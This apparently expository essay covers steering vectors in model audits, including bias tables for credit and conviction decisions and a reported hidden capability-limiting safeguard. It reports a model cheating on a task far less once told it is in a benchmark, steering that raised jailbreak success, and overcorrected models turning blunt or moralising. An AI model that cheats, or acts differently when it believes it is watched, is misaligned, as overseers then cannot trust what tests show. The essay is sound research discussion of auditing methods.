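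An auditor usually tests for gender bias by changing "male" to "female" in an application and comparing the model's decisions. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, instead leave the gender unstated and change it inside the model. They first remove whatever the activation h already contains along the gender direction, then add a chosen amount:

h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv

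Here ρ is the activation's position along the direction, measured from a neutral point, and v̂ is the vector v scaled to length 1. The researchers vary λ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) and fit a line to the model's decisions. The slope is the bias score, and a slope near zero means the decision doesn't depend on what they steered.

The experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and invented decisions about credit, criminal trials, university admissions and medicine. In the table, a negative number for credit means the model rated women as bad risks less often than men, and a positive number for conviction means it convicted more often when the defendant was black. The second vector in each row comes from a different dataset. All figures are in percentage points.

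| Model and decision | Changing the prompt | First vector | Second vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, bad credit risk | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Fin-Llama3, bad credit risk | 1.10 | −3.66 | −2.15 |
| Ministral, conviction | −0.29 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Saul (a legal model), conviction | 2.91 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Steering often indicated much more bias than changing the prompt did. This could mean that the model infers gender from subtle cues that the usual test doesn't change, or that the vector changes something besides gender.

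Saul's result shows why the difference matters. The first race vector came from sentences in African American Language and their mainstream English versions. Some of the originals were Twitter posts, so the vector may partly encode informality. If a model convicts more often when a defendant sounds informal, an auditor could mistakenly report this as a dependence on race. With the second vector, which came from people writing about racial identity, Saul's score fell from 19.66 to 4.62. Much of the first result may therefore not have been about race, although the vectors also differed in layer and scale.

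Cyberey and colleagues did check for side effects. For each fact in a credit application, such as credit history, they calculated the share of the variation in decisions that it explains, known as a first-order Sobol' index:

S_i = Var(E[y | x_i]) / Var(y)

where y is the decision and x_i the fact. For the five most important facts, steering changed the index by at most 0.01. Adding names to the applications changed it by up to 0.07. The vector therefore hardly altered how much weight the model gave to the rest of the application.

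But this check can't detect a side effect that is the same for everyone. Suppose the gender vector also raises every applicant's predicted probability of bad credit by 5 percentage points, so three applicants go from 20, 40 and 60 percent to 25, 45 and 65. The variances in the formula don't change, so neither does the index, but the bias score is now 5 points. The auditor would report gender discrimination, even though the increase came from the side effect and not from gender.

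Random vectors would help reveal such a problem, but the main experiments don't include any. Another check would be to ask the steered model for predictions unrelated to people, such as whether a bridge needs repairs. If those also became more pessimistic, the bias score would be suspect.

The better evidence for the credit result comes from a test that didn't use steering. When Cyberey and colleagues left gender unstated but gave applicants strongly masculine or feminine names, Llama's score was −4.26, close to the result from steering. Names also suggest age and social background, so this test doesn't isolate gender either. But names and steering probably don't share the same side effects, so their agreement is more convincing than either result alone. The steering scores were also low for most models on admissions and medicine, so the method doesn't find bias everywhere.

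### Fixes that pass their own test

Developers usually judge whether a correction worked by measuring the fault it was meant to fix. In Goyal and Daumé's experiment, steering against needless refusals would have passed this test, and developers would have missed the increase in successful jailbreaks.

Training against flattery offers a milder example. To make the effects of training easier to see, Anthropic's researchers exaggerated the differences between an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the final one. The exaggerated model became blunt, sometimes opening with "Let me offer a reality check here" when a user got a fact wrong. Anthropic thinks training against flattery probably caused this, and that taking such training too far could make a model rude. A test that measured only flattery would score the rude model as an improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 later showed much less flattery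 than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more answers that were discouraging or moralising, though nobody has shown that one change caused the other.

Side effects are even harder to discover when users don't know about the edit. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would have safeguards, hidden from users, against helping to develop frontier AI models. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, these were meant to make the model less effective, using methods that included steering vectors. After strong criticism, Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours. If Anthropic had kept the safeguards hidden, a user whose harmless request triggered them by mistake would have seen only a worse answer and had no reason to report it as a side effect.

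### When less precision is enough

Some of this work doesn't need a perfectly specific edit. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may only need to isolate a group of related concepts, while knowledge editing has to isolate individual ones. They also discuss a pragmatic view from Nanda and colleagues, who would judge work on model internals by its success on well-chosen practical tasks rather than by whether it finds the true variables. This is a reasonable standard for corrections. If a vector reliably stops a chatbot from inventing sources, and broad tests find no serious harm, it doesn't matter much whether the vector also affects the chatbot's tone.

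Rough edits are also acceptable for generating leads. If a steered model does something alarming, researchers can look for ordinary prompts that produce the same behaviour and drop the lead if they find none. Edits need to be precise when the steered model's behaviour is itself the evidence, as in a claim about an honesty variable, an estimate of hidden misbehaviour or a finding of discrimination.

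Another objection to requiring precise edits is that alignment training is supposed to have wide effects, and often generalises too little. This applies to corrections by fine-tuning, where the target set is very large. Even these corrections must be specific, because a model that becomes more honest should not also become worse at arithmetic. The objection doesn't apply to explanations, safety tests or audits, which all depend on changing one thing at a time.

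Prompts can replace steering in some tests and for some corrections, where they often have fewer side effects. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that invites cheating and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment covers only one task, but it measures the effect of test awareness without editing the activations, so it can't damage the model's internal computations.

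Researchers can tell a model in a prompt that it is in a test, but insisting that everything is real may make the model more likely to treat the situation as a test. Estimating how a model would behave if it took the situation to be real therefore requires either steering or a test realistic enough to pass for ordinary use. For audits, prompts are a useful second method, as the names were for credit decisions, though different prompts can also give conflicting results. Naming a defendant's race explicitly lowered Saul's conviction rate for black defendants by 14.70 points relative to white ones, while using dialect raised it by 2.91 points. Prompts are least useful for the question about honesty, because an instruction to be honest can change a model's answers without showing which part of the model produced the change.
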